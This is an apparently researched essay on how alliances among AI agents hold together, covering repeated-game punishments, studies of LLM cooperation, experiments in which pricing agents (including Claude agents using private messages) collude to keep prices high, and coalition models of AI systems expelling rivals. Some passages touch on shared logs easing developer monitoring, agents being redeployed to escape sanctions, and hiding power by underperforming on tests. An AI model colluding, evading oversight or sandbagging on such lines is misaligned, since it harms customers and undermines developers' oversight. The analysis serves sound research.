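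### Punishments that the allies would carry out

A punishment deters only if the punisher would go through with it. If punishing also harms the punisher, it must expect something worse for holding back, and whoever would impose that second punishment needs a reason to do so too. Fudenberg and Maskin describe how this leads to an endless series of threats, each backing up the one before.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that players need only one agreed course of play and one punishment for each player, so an alliance of two needs three plans. This arrangement is known as a simple penal code. Any offence by a player, large or small, sets off that player's punishment, which starts again from the beginning if the player resists it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* restates the condition under which this works: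 at every point in every plan, a player could gain no more by deviating than it would lose through its punishment.

Grim trigger meets this condition in the example, but its punishment also hurts the ally that did nothing wrong. When A defects and both allies stop cooperating, B's payoff also falls from 34 to 30. A could propose that they skip the punishment and keep cooperating, and B would be better off agreeing. If A expects B to agree, the threat of punishment does not deter A from defecting.

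Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study agreements that survive such proposals. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer another plan in the same agreement to the one they are supposed to follow. Grim trigger fails this test because both allies would rather go back to hindering C than continue the punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B can make a punishment hold by having the defector cooperate alone for a while. After defecting, A would hinder C by itself for one period and get 28, while B would stop hindering C and get 36. B does better during the punishment than before it, so it has no reason to forgive A early.

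A's side of the bargain also works out:

- Defecting gains A 2 now and costs it 6 in the next period, because it gets 28 instead of 34. It is not worthwhile if 6δ ≥ 2, which again means δ ≥ 1/3.
- Refusing to make amends also gains A 2, since it gets 30 instead of 28. But the punishment then starts again in the next period, which costs A another 6, so the same condition makes it comply.

The threat of renegotiation therefore does not raise the threshold here. It also leaves C worse off than under grim trigger, because one rival keeps hindering C during the punishment.

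This solution requires the allies to know who defected. The firms in Green and Porter's model see only a common price, so they can't single anyone out and have to punish everybody, including themselves. Some games also limit what a renegotiation-proof agreement can achieve. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two sellers competing on price can sustain full collusion only if each gets at least about 32% of the joint profit. This rules out very unequal splits, which the folk theorem allows.

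### A known last period

Every punishment described so far happens in a later period, so it matters whether the players know which period is the last. Suppose A and B know that they will deal with each other exactly ten times. In the tenth period, neither can lose anything later by defecting, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth period can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation however patient the players are.

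A foreseeable end undermines only agreements that need enforcement. If hindering C costs less than 6, A and B each do it even in the last period, because each gains from it individually. An alliance that does need enforcement may face this problem because it is succeeding. Once C is close to giving up, both allies can tell that the alliance will soon end, and each would rather leave the last of the hindering to the other.

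The argument also depends on the players being certain about when the game ends and how their partners will behave. If they know only that each period may be the last, δ includes the chance of another period and the earlier conditions apply. Even with a fixed end, cooperation can survive for most of a long game if each player thinks there is a small chance that its partner will cooperate until somebody defects, even against the partner's own interest. Fudenberg and Maskin show that small doubts of this general kind can restore the full range of outcomes the folk theorem allows.

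People don't follow backward induction at first. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one. Participants gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect after that. With experience, that round moved earlier, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that in simulations some cooperation remained even after a great deal of practice.

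Language models seem to be even less consistent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, but did not reason backwards from the last round. Smaller models behaved the same in both cases. The study cites a report of frontier models defecting in the last round, so these results may differ for more capable models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through all 15 rounds when the end was hidden.

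Models from different developers can also react to a likely end in opposite ways. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each round had up to a 75% chance of being the last. At 75%, δ is at most 0.25, which would be too low to sustain the agreement between A and B. In that case, Google's Gemini models defected every time, as the theory predicts, but OpenAI's models cooperated every time. An agent that calculates correctly can therefore misjudge its partner if it assumes that the partner calculates too. Newer models may behave differently.

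Tewolde and colleagues found that the level of δ made no difference to cooperation in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is not very surprising, because cooperation was an equilibrium at every level they tested (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). With their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.5.

### Speed, memory, logs and replacement

AI agents can react faster than firms, which makes alliances easier to sustain because a defector profits only until its partner responds. Suppose A values a payoff a month away at 0.3 times a payoff today. If the allies check on each other monthly, δ is 0.3 and the agreement fails. If they check twice a month, δ is about 0.55 and it holds. But more frequent checks also cause more false alarms unless each check is more reliable. Speed also gives little protection against bribery, because a bribe has to make up for the whole future value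 of the alliance. With δ = 0.9, checking twice as often raises the bribe needed to make A defect only from 34 to 36.

The effect of memory is less clear. Grim trigger needs little of it, since A only has to remember whether both allies did their part last time. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria*, firms that remember more of the past collude more. But in *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that longer memory often makes language models cooperate less. They had copies of seven openly available models play four games and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

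When they could see no past rounds, most models cooperated little in most of the games. They typically cooperated most when they could see up to five past rounds. As the history grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The drop was sometimes large. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it saw two past rounds, but in only 21% when it saw 80.

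Liu and colleagues then replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, and much of the cooperation came back. This suggests that the problem was mainly the content of the history rather than its length. A defection stays visible for longer in a long history, which may have the same effect as a longer punishment after a false alarm. An alliance of such agents might last longer if its members could see only the last few rounds.

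Shared logs should strengthen an alliance. If A and B can read accurate records of each other's actions, they notice more defections and have fewer false alarms, and both effects lower the required δ. The records also show who defected, so the allies can use the punishment in which the defector works alone. Green and Porter exclude accurate, up-to-date information about market shares from their model for a similar reason, since firms that have it would never need to start a price war. But agents can falsify logs, and developers can read them. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that collusion thrives when members monitor one another closely and outsiders do not, so shared logs may also weaken the alliance by making it easier for developers to monitor.

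Replacing an AI with a new version mostly makes an alliance harder to sustain. If a partner is replaced with probability r in each period, and its successor does not honour the agreement, the condition becomes δ(1 − r) ≥ 1/3, just as with false alarms. The effect is small if periods are short relative to a version's lifetime. A version that lasts 100 periods on average has r = 0.01, which raises the threshold for δ only from 0.333 to 0.337.

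A bigger problem for the allies is that a defector can escape punishment by being replaced. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost and redeploy it as a new one with a clean record. They raise this as an obstacle to regulators who want to sanction colluding agents, but it equally hinders an ally that wants to punish a defector. Reputation may not solve this problem. When Tewolde and colleagues gave the models a new partner in every round and showed them that partner's record, average payoffs fell from 0.59 to 0.32 on the same scale. Payoffs fell to 0.23 when the models also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

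An AI system's successor could inherit its logs and instructions and keep to the agreement, in which case replacement would hardly matter. Otherwise, replacement does more damage to the agreement if the developer announces the date in advance, because the allies then know which period is their last.

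## Whether AI agents punish partners who break price agreements

The best evidence on whether AI agents punish a partner for defecting comes from simulated markets, where agents set prices and the experimenter can see every move. Collusion in these markets mostly harms customers, who pay too much, but the sellers face much the same problem as two allies hindering a rival. The sellers do better if they both keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other.

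### Where the claim comes from

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs compete as sellers. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated profit from charging each price, given the most recent pair of prices. It tries prices at random at first, updates the table with the profits it makes, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest estimates. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

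In this market, a product costs 1 to make, and customers shift towards the cheaper seller, but not all at once. Two competing sellers would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. If we scale demand so that each seller earns 22 per period at the lower price, each earns 34 at the higher one. A seller that undercuts a partner charging 1.92 can earn about 41 for one period. With grim trigger, the lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price is therefore (41 − 34)/(41 − 22), or roughly 0.4, well below the programs' δ of 0.95.

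The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to high prices, usually within five to seven periods. The punishment made cheating unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively.

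This is strong evidence of learned punishment, but the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn it. Their strategies were also specific to their partners. When the programs were paired with new partners, their share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, though it recovered as they adapted.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices from the last 100 periods, wrote notes to itself, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, and without that hint, profits came close to those of a monopoly.

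Fish and colleagues give two reasons to think that the agents rewarded and punished each other. First, an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Without the hint about undercutting, when the rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's next price tended to be lower by 0.10. With the hint, it tended to be lower by only 0.02. Second, when the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The second result shows that fear of a price war can keep prices up, but not whether the partner would have started one.

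In 2026, they repeated the main experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive 1.47.

### Testing for punishment in a copied market

After a rival cuts its price, a seller may lower its own because that now earns more, rather than to punish the rival. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports that in this market, a seller that maximizes only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for every unit its rival cuts. Prices that move together are therefore weak evidence of punishment.

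Tran and Yu test for punishment more directly. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes and the random numbers that will affect their later choices. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period, then let both versions continue. Any later difference between the versions should come from the cut, apart from some randomness that they could not remove.

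Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test forces one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. To count as enforcement, the response must be larger than a seller maximising its current profit would make, and it must make the cut unprofitable. The reason for the response doesn't matter, so an agent that only copies its rival's last price can enforce a cartel.

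The test does detect agents that are known to punish. Q-learning programs cut their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut, and Qwen3-8B, an open language model instructed to punish, cut its price by 1.72 times the forced cut. In both cases, cheating lost money. But because the forced cut lasts only one period, the test could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating.

### How the training partner matters

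Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. Its training partner was a copy of itself, a program playing tit-for-tat (copying the model's last price), or a program that often cheated. They then paired each trained model with its own copy and ran the test. The table shows the first training run with each kind of partner. Profit is scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

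| Partner in training | Profit with its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

The model that trained with its own copy learned to charge cost plus 0.5, which is close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It still added 0.5 when all the other amounts in the market were ten times as large, so it had learned a fixed markup rather than how the market worked. Its copy had never systematically undercut it, so training gave it no reason to respond to the other seller's price.

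The model that trained with tit-for-tat learned to keep its price high, because cutting it would make the partner cut too. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model had no chance to learn how to respond to cheating. When it met its own copy, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. If one cheated, the other did nothing, and a 10% cut gained the cheater 0.39 of a normal period's competitive profit. In all three training runs, each seller ended up keeping its price high to avoid a punishment that the other would not have carried out.

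The cheating program undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. The model could have stopped the cheating for ten periods by starting a costly price war, but it learned to copy the cheater's last price instead. Two copies of this model also charged twice their cost and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit. When one copy was forced to cut its price, the other matched the cut in full and prices stayed lower for several periods, so the copy that cut first lost 0.18 of a period's competitive profit.

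This enforcement was not reliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times with different random seeds, and the copies enforced high prices in four runs, two of them only narrowly. In three other runs, prices were high but a copy could profit by cutting its price by 10%. In the last two, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

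Even the pairs that punished a 10% cut could not prevent smaller ones. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other seller matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. One reason is that the copies charged 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price of 1.92, so a small cut by both brought them closer to the most profitable price.

A price war early in an episode would have earned the model more than matching the cheater did. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and in each run the model tried a price war just 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learning programs, which try every price, found this strategy in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language model, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

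Tran and Yu then forced a price war in one of every ten responses to cheating. The model learned to start price wars in all four training runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where the wars had been forced. At the prices the copies settled on, a copy could still gain by cutting its price 10%. Developers could therefore train an agent to punish harshly in some situations and find that it rarely does so in others.

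### Models that only have a prompt

Companies often use language models without training them for a particular market. Tran and Yu tested nine such pricing agents, and only GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting punished a partner for cutting its price. When the partner cut its price by 10%, the agent's own cut was 1.01 times as large. A seller maximising its current profit would have made a cut 0.37 times as large.

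But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. The longer runs by Fish and colleagues gave profits of about 1.22 times that level. So an agent that is ready to punish can still fail to establish high prices with its partner.

Agents' written responses don't reliably predict whether they will punish. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Some openly available models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate.

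Tran and Yu also checked the statistical evidence that Fish and colleagues had used. They told OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish its rival. Its price still moved by 0.21 for each one-unit change in its rival's previous price, about twice what Fish and colleagues had measured for GPT-4. This pattern in GPT-4's prices therefore does not establish that it punished its partner, though it may have.

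These results may not hold for more capable models. Tran and Yu did not test any frontier model from Anthropic or Google and trained only models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### High prices without enforcement

The model trained with tit-for-tat and the model trained with the cheater charge the same prices and earn almost the same profits when each is paired with a copy of itself. An observer would call both pairs cartels. But in one pair, either seller could gain by cheating, and the high prices last only as long as neither tries.

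Tran and Yu found that Q-learning programs in a simulated financial market moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel behavior. Yet when one program traded more aggressively, the others did not react, and it made more money. The programs had stopped placing aggressive orders because random price movements had made some of them look bad.

Prices can rise even where punishment is impossible. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) ran 40 simulations with four sellers each. A Q-learning table set each seller's prices, and the small language model attached to it barely affected them. Sellers kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds in half of the simulations and changed partners at random about every 50 rounds in the rest. The simulations also differed in whether sellers could see their rival's prices and whether they could send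 messages.

Sellers with a permanent partner earned more than sellers with rotating partners in all 20 comparisons. The average difference was 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits (95% confidence interval 20% to 35%). When sellers could not see their rival's prices, and so could not punish a price cut, permanent partners' profits were 53% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and rotating partners' were 23%. In about 80% of tests on permanent partners here, a price cut would have immediately raised the seller's profit and the rival would not have responded.

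Arslan and colleagues suggest that two sellers who always meet learn from the same run of prices. If both happen to charge a high price, both do well and become more likely to do it again, without either having to threaten the other. About half of the predictions they made to test this explanation came true, so it is plausible but not established.

A test of whether permanent partners punish more was inconclusive. It had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect considered important. Where sellers could see each other's prices, the profit advantage of permanent partners shrank during training and may have disappeared by the end.

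Some language models behave similarly without training. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned more with a permanent partner than with changing partners when the prompt left out the rival's price. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B kept prices high whether or not their partner changed. An alliance could perhaps also form by habit, without any threat of punishment, and changing partners might then disrupt it.

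### How the agents' owners set them up

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Some agents saw the full history of prices, including the rival's, and chose a new price every period. Against copies of themselves, they kept prices high, and customers got 15% of the total gains from trade. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 periods. Their prices ended up close to the competitive level, and customers got 95% of the gains.

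Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, to find out which difference mattered. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary each roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. Asking for a mix of prices instead of a single price made little difference. These results fit the theory that collusion is harder when partners cannot monitor each other. But the agents may also have thought less about their rival when they could not see its prices. They discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes when they had full histories and visible prices, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and no rival prices.

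Agents with full information did not always punish cheating. In one run, an agent charged the maximum price of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged slightly less and took every customer. The rival earned 66% of the profits, and the first agent never responded. In another run, a conventional learning program kept its price just below a language model's. The program profited from this for most of the run, because the model gave up on high prices only after about 200 of the 300 periods.

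High prices could also last with more sellers. Prices repeatedly fell and recovered among three agents with full information. When there were four, all of them charged the maximum price from period 74 on and split the profits equally. But Bichler and colleagues ran each market only once and did not force any agent to cheat, so they do not claim that the high prices were an equilibrium.

### Private messages and auctions

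In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight Claude agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Among agents with a private channel, one offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

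The game is good evidence that capable agents can start colluding quickly, even in groups of up to eight. Matching could also enforce the high price, as it did for some of the small models that trained with a cheater. But this depends on how the Claude agents would respond if one undercut the others, and Anthropic does not report forcing any of them to do so. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same publication, agents that could communicate all chose the same strategy and then defected at the same time. Agents that think alike may therefore abandon an agreement together, before any has to punish another.

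Agents can also agree to cooperate without threatening each other. Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period in their financial market. About 80% of the messages proposed acting together. No message contained a threat, and no trader responded when Tran and Yu forced another to deviate.

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers, and sellers can collude by holding out for higher prices. Tran and Yu cite *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) as an example of language model agents coordinating their offers. But they point out that most research of this kind measures only outcomes such as prices, and these don't show whether an agent would punish a partner who broke the agreement.

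Fish and colleagues tested an auction in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder pays its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value, and any profit the agents keep comes at the auctioneer's expense. A small change in the instructions had a large effect on that profit. When told that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

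In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, a resource that real AI agents might compete for. The prompt recommended low bids and told the agents to punish anyone who exploited them. The agents learned to keep their bids low, which left all of them better off. This shows that the models can follow such a strategy, but not that they would choose it on their own.

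### From overcharging customers to hindering a rival

Punishing a partner may be easier in an alliance against a rival than in a price cartel. A price war reduces the punisher's own profit, which may be why the models rarely tried one. In the example with agents A, B and C, A can punish B just by no longer hindering C. Once B has stopped hindering C, this also leaves A better off.

A and B would not need to plan a punishment if each copied what the other did in the previous period, as the matching models did with prices. If A defects once, it gains 2. In the next period, B stops hindering C while A resumes, so A loses 6. They keep swapping roles, and A alternately gains 2 and loses 6. Defecting leaves A no better off if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. A small language model can learn this kind of rule from a partner that cheats.

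Copying works well in the example partly because each ally either hinders C or does not. Allies that can choose how much effort to put in may each find it worthwhile to do slightly less than they agreed, just as small price cuts were profitable in the market.

Monitoring a partner is probably harder in an alliance against a rival than in a price agreement. Sellers can often see each other's exact prices, but an ally may not know how much its partner has done to hinder the target. The markets with hidden prices may therefore be the better comparison. In those markets, prices either rose less or rose even though no one could punish a price cut.

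The customers in these markets follow a fixed formula, so they can't retaliate against the sellers or pay one of them to leave the cartel, as a rival could. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an alliance would survive against a target that could respond in these ways.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether pricing agents would work together to drive out a competitor or deter a new one. Calvano and colleagues came closest, but their extra seller entered and left the market at random, so the others had no way to keep it out. In that experiment, the programs earned less than 60% of the extra profit possible from collusion, punishments were mild, and cheating was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

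Bichler and colleagues saw a single agent take 89% of the profits in one three-seller market and all of them in another. The agent could set prices in finer steps than its two rivals and charged just below the lowest price they could set. This harmed the rivals, but the agent acted alone.

The test by Tran and Yu could be adapted to study an alliance directly. Experimenters could let three agents pay to raise one another's costs and wait until two of them were paying to raise the third's. They could then copy the game, force one ally to stop paying in the copy, and see whether its partner stops too.

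## How unequal power decides which alliances last

In the examples so far, the worst thing an ally could do was stop helping. If A and B can also attack each other, the stronger of the two may turn on the weaker once they have beaten C. If B is stronger, A can foresee that B will attack it next and refuse to join, which leaves C safe even though A and B together could beat it.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). They had juntas and committees in mind, but the mathematics does not depend on the members being people.

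### Which alliances are stable

Each player in the model has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can expel everyone else for good. The players remaining at the end divide a prize in proportion to their power, so a player with power 3 in a group with power 12 gets a quarter. Every player wants to be in the final group and wants the other members to have as little power as possible, since this makes the player's own share larger. Promises are not binding, so a strong player cannot win over a weak one by offering an equal split, because it could go back on the offer later.

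An alliance is stable if no smaller group inside it both holds a majority of its power and is itself stable. This definition refers to itself, but we can apply it by starting with the smallest groups:

- One player alone is always stable.
- Two players with different amounts of power are never stable, because the stronger one has a majority and can expel the other.
- Three players with different amounts of power are stable if each has less than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of them would be expelled next, so it refuses.

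In a larger population, several stable groups may each have a majority. Any two of these groups have at least one member in common, and that member prefers the group with less power because its share is larger there. The stable majority with the least power therefore prevails.

If A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, they form a stable alliance and get 25%, 33% and 42% of the prize. If D joins with a power of 10, it has less than half of the total of 22, but it is stronger than any two of the others, so any group of three that included D would end with D alone. A, B and C together have 12, which is enough to expel D, and they can trust one another not to expel anyone else afterwards. They therefore expel D, which gets nothing even though it is the strongest player.

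When A, B, C and D have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest player, A, loses instead. A, B and C could again outvote D, but C would then expel A and B, because its 7 is more than their combined 6. The only stable group of three is B, C and D, since B and C together have 11 against D's 10. They expel A, although B's share rises only from 17% to 19%.

A player can therefore have too much power for its own good. In the first example, D would do better if it could cut its power from 10 to 4.9. The stable majority with the least power would then be A, B and D. D would get 41% of the prize, and C, now the strongest, would get nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may give up their guns so that a group will accept them. The developer of a leading AI system could perhaps give up computing power in a way that others could check. Deliberately performing badly on tests would not be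 enough, because it hides power without removing it.

The players could also fail to reach the predicted outcome. In one version of the model, they take turns proposing whom to keep, and then vote. If everyone votes against every proposal, no player can change the result by switching its own vote, so A, B and C might never expel D. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this out by requiring each player to cast the vote that is best for it however the others vote. Real agents might need to talk before voting to avoid it.

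### Systems of comparable capability

If three players have exactly equal power, a pair is stable, because neither member has a majority over the other. The pair also has two thirds of the total power, so it can expel the third player. The model does not determine which pair forms.

Differences in power as small as 1% can reverse this result. If the three players have powers of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, one member of every pair has a slight majority of the pair's power, so no pair is stable and all three players stay.

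Acemoglu and colleagues exclude exact ties in power because two groups will almost never have equal power if power can take any value. That is reasonable for politicians, but copies of one AI model with the same tools and computing budget have equal power by design. The table applies the definition of stability to both cases and shows how many systems remain at the end.

| Systems at the start | Left if exactly equal | Left if nearly equal |
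|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |

With four or five nearly equal systems, the three weakest expel the rest.

Copies of one model may not count as separate players. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a group can count as one player if it has clear preferences and its members have no trouble cooperating. Ten copies that reliably pursue the same goal would be one player with up to ten times the power of a single copy. Copies with different instructions are more like separate players, and if one has more computing time or better access than another, they are no longer equal in power.

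The protection from near-ties also depends on a tiny majority being enough to expel the others. Suppose instead that a group needs 55% of the power to do so. In a pair with powers of 1.02 and 1.00, the stronger system has only 50.5% of the power, so it cannot expel its partner, and pairs become stable again. The two weakest systems have 66% of the total and expel the strongest. The same is true of any requirement between about 50.3% and 66.3%. Some pair can expel the third system unless the requirement is above 67%. Requiring a larger majority can therefore make exclusion more likely, because it makes the smaller alliance safe for its members.

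Uncertainty has a similar effect. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's power, but two comparable systems may not know which of them would win a fight. If A thinks it has an even chance of beating B, it can expect half the prize on average from helping to expel C, but only a third from leaving things as they are. If A cared only about its average payoff, it would join whenever it thought its chance of beating B was above one third. It might still refuse if losing meant being shut down and it strongly wanted to avoid that.

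The reassuring result for near-ties is therefore fragile. Three AI systems of similar capability would probably not know which was ahead, and none could count on a 1% advantage to win. They are likely to behave more like exactly equal players, two of whom can ally against the third.

A system's choice to seek an ally can reveal something about its strength. *To Deter Or To Moderate?* models two players who decide whether to ally before a conflict, when neither knows how strong the other is. If they ignore what their choices reveal, strong players prefer to stand alone and weak ones look for partners. But if each player draws conclusions from the other's choice, both have a reason to deceive, and the pattern can break down. For instance, a weak system might turn down an alliance to look strong.

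### When capabilities change

Small changes in power usually leave the final group unchanged, but upgrades to AI systems can be large. Suppose that A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, have expelled D. Their group remains stable until one member becomes stronger than the other two combined. For C, that means a power above 7, so a new version that raises its power to 8 would let it expel both allies.

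A and B should consider this before they expel D, because if C is about to be upgraded, they need D as a counterweight. If A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 8 and 10, the stable majority with the least power is A, C and D, and they expel B. C's upgrade brings D into the alliance and pushes B out, even though B's own power has not changed.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that under simple majority rule, adding or removing a single player makes a stable group unstable, except when there are exact ties. For example, if C's developer retires it, B can expel A. An alliance among AI systems could therefore collapse because of an unrelated product decision.

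Acemoglu and colleagues assume fixed powers, so these examples compare the situation before and after a change and do not show what players would do if they expected a long series of upgrades. Frequent upgrades might make a system less willing to betray its ally, because the ally could soon be the stronger one, or more eager to strike while it is ahead.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Game theorists had already applied the same kind of test to a wider range of games. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of players can gain by changing their strategies together. They count only changes from which no smaller part of the group would want to deviate again.

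If A and B meet only once in the example with a hindrance cost of 8, both would gain by starting to hinder C together, but each would then do even better by stopping. The joint switch is not self-enforcing, so leaving C alone is coalition-proof.

Coalition-proofness takes the strategies of outsiders as given, which makes it a poor guide to some alliances. In the step race, A gains nothing from the alliance as long as C keeps picking 5, so the original arrangement counts as coalition-proof. But the alliance could succeed if C expected A to hold out and gave way.

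Many games also have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Suppose that any two of three players can take the whole prize and split it as they like. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer A 60% to switch sides. B can then make a better offer to A or C, and so on without end. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues avoids this because power alone determines the shares, so there is nothing to bargain over.

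That makes fixed shares one of the model's most important assumptions. When A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, D needs only one ally to win. It could offer A half the prize, twice what A gets from the alliance against D. A would have to refuse, because D would expel it afterwards. If a contract could bind D to its offer, A would accept unless B and C made a better one. Enforceable promises could therefore help the strongest system escape an alliance against it.

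### The balance of power

Niou and Ordeshook (1986) model countries that can seize one another's resources. As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a group needs more than half of the total to win. But countries can answer a threat with a counter-threat, as Bloch (2010) explains in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*. A country survives if it is essential, meaning it belongs to at least one winning group that could no longer win if any one member left.

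When players A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, all four are essential, because D can win with any one of the others, and A, B and C can win together. All four therefore survive, whereas in the other model D is expelled. The two models agree when the powers are 1, 5, 7 and 9. Any two of the three stronger players can win, so the weakest never affects whether an alliance wins and is eliminated in both models.

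One reason for the disagreement is that countries can hand over resources to save themselves. Suppose A has 3 units of resources, B has 4 and C has 5, and A and B threaten C. C can give 2 units to B, which raises B to exactly half of the total. B is then safe from the other two and no longer needs A's help, and C survives with 3. According to Bloch, the only distributions that no group could gain by overturning are those in which one country holds exactly half.

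Which model suits AI systems better depends on what their power consists of. A system or its developer can transfer money and computing time, so a target with plenty of either may buy off one of its attackers. The target cannot easily transfer skill at planning or programming, and giving away a copy of itself would strengthen the attacker without weakening the target.

Bloch reports an early estimate that only 27% of allied countries honoured their commitments, which no court enforces. A later study checked what the treaties actually required and put the figure closer to 75%. It is therefore too pessimistic to assume that promises between states mean nothing. Some political scientists explain this by supposing that a country which deserts an ally suffers an "honor cost", such as anger among its own voters. It is unclear what would play this role for an AI system.

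### Fighting over the spoils

In both of these models, the stronger side always wins. Economists who study contests usually assume that the stronger side only has a better chance of winning. In the standard version, each player chooses how much effort to make, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The table applies Bloch's general formulas for this case to three equal players and a prize of 1, assuming that A and B contribute equally if they ally. Each payoff is a player's expected winnings minus its effort.

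| Arrangement | Chance that A or B wins | Payoff to each of A and B | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete separately | 67% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A and B ally and split the prize | 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| A and B ally and then fight over the prize | 20% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| A and B ally and both enjoy the full prize | 50% | 0.38 | 0.25 |

If A and B have to fight each other after they win, they lose most of what they had when they form the alliance. Victory is worth less to each of them, because they will spend half of the prize on the second fight and each will get only half of the rest. Each also benefits from the other's effort and so contributes less itself. C, which would keep the whole prize, puts in four times as much effort as A and B combined. Even if A and B were guaranteed an equal split, they would only be as well off as they were before the alliance.

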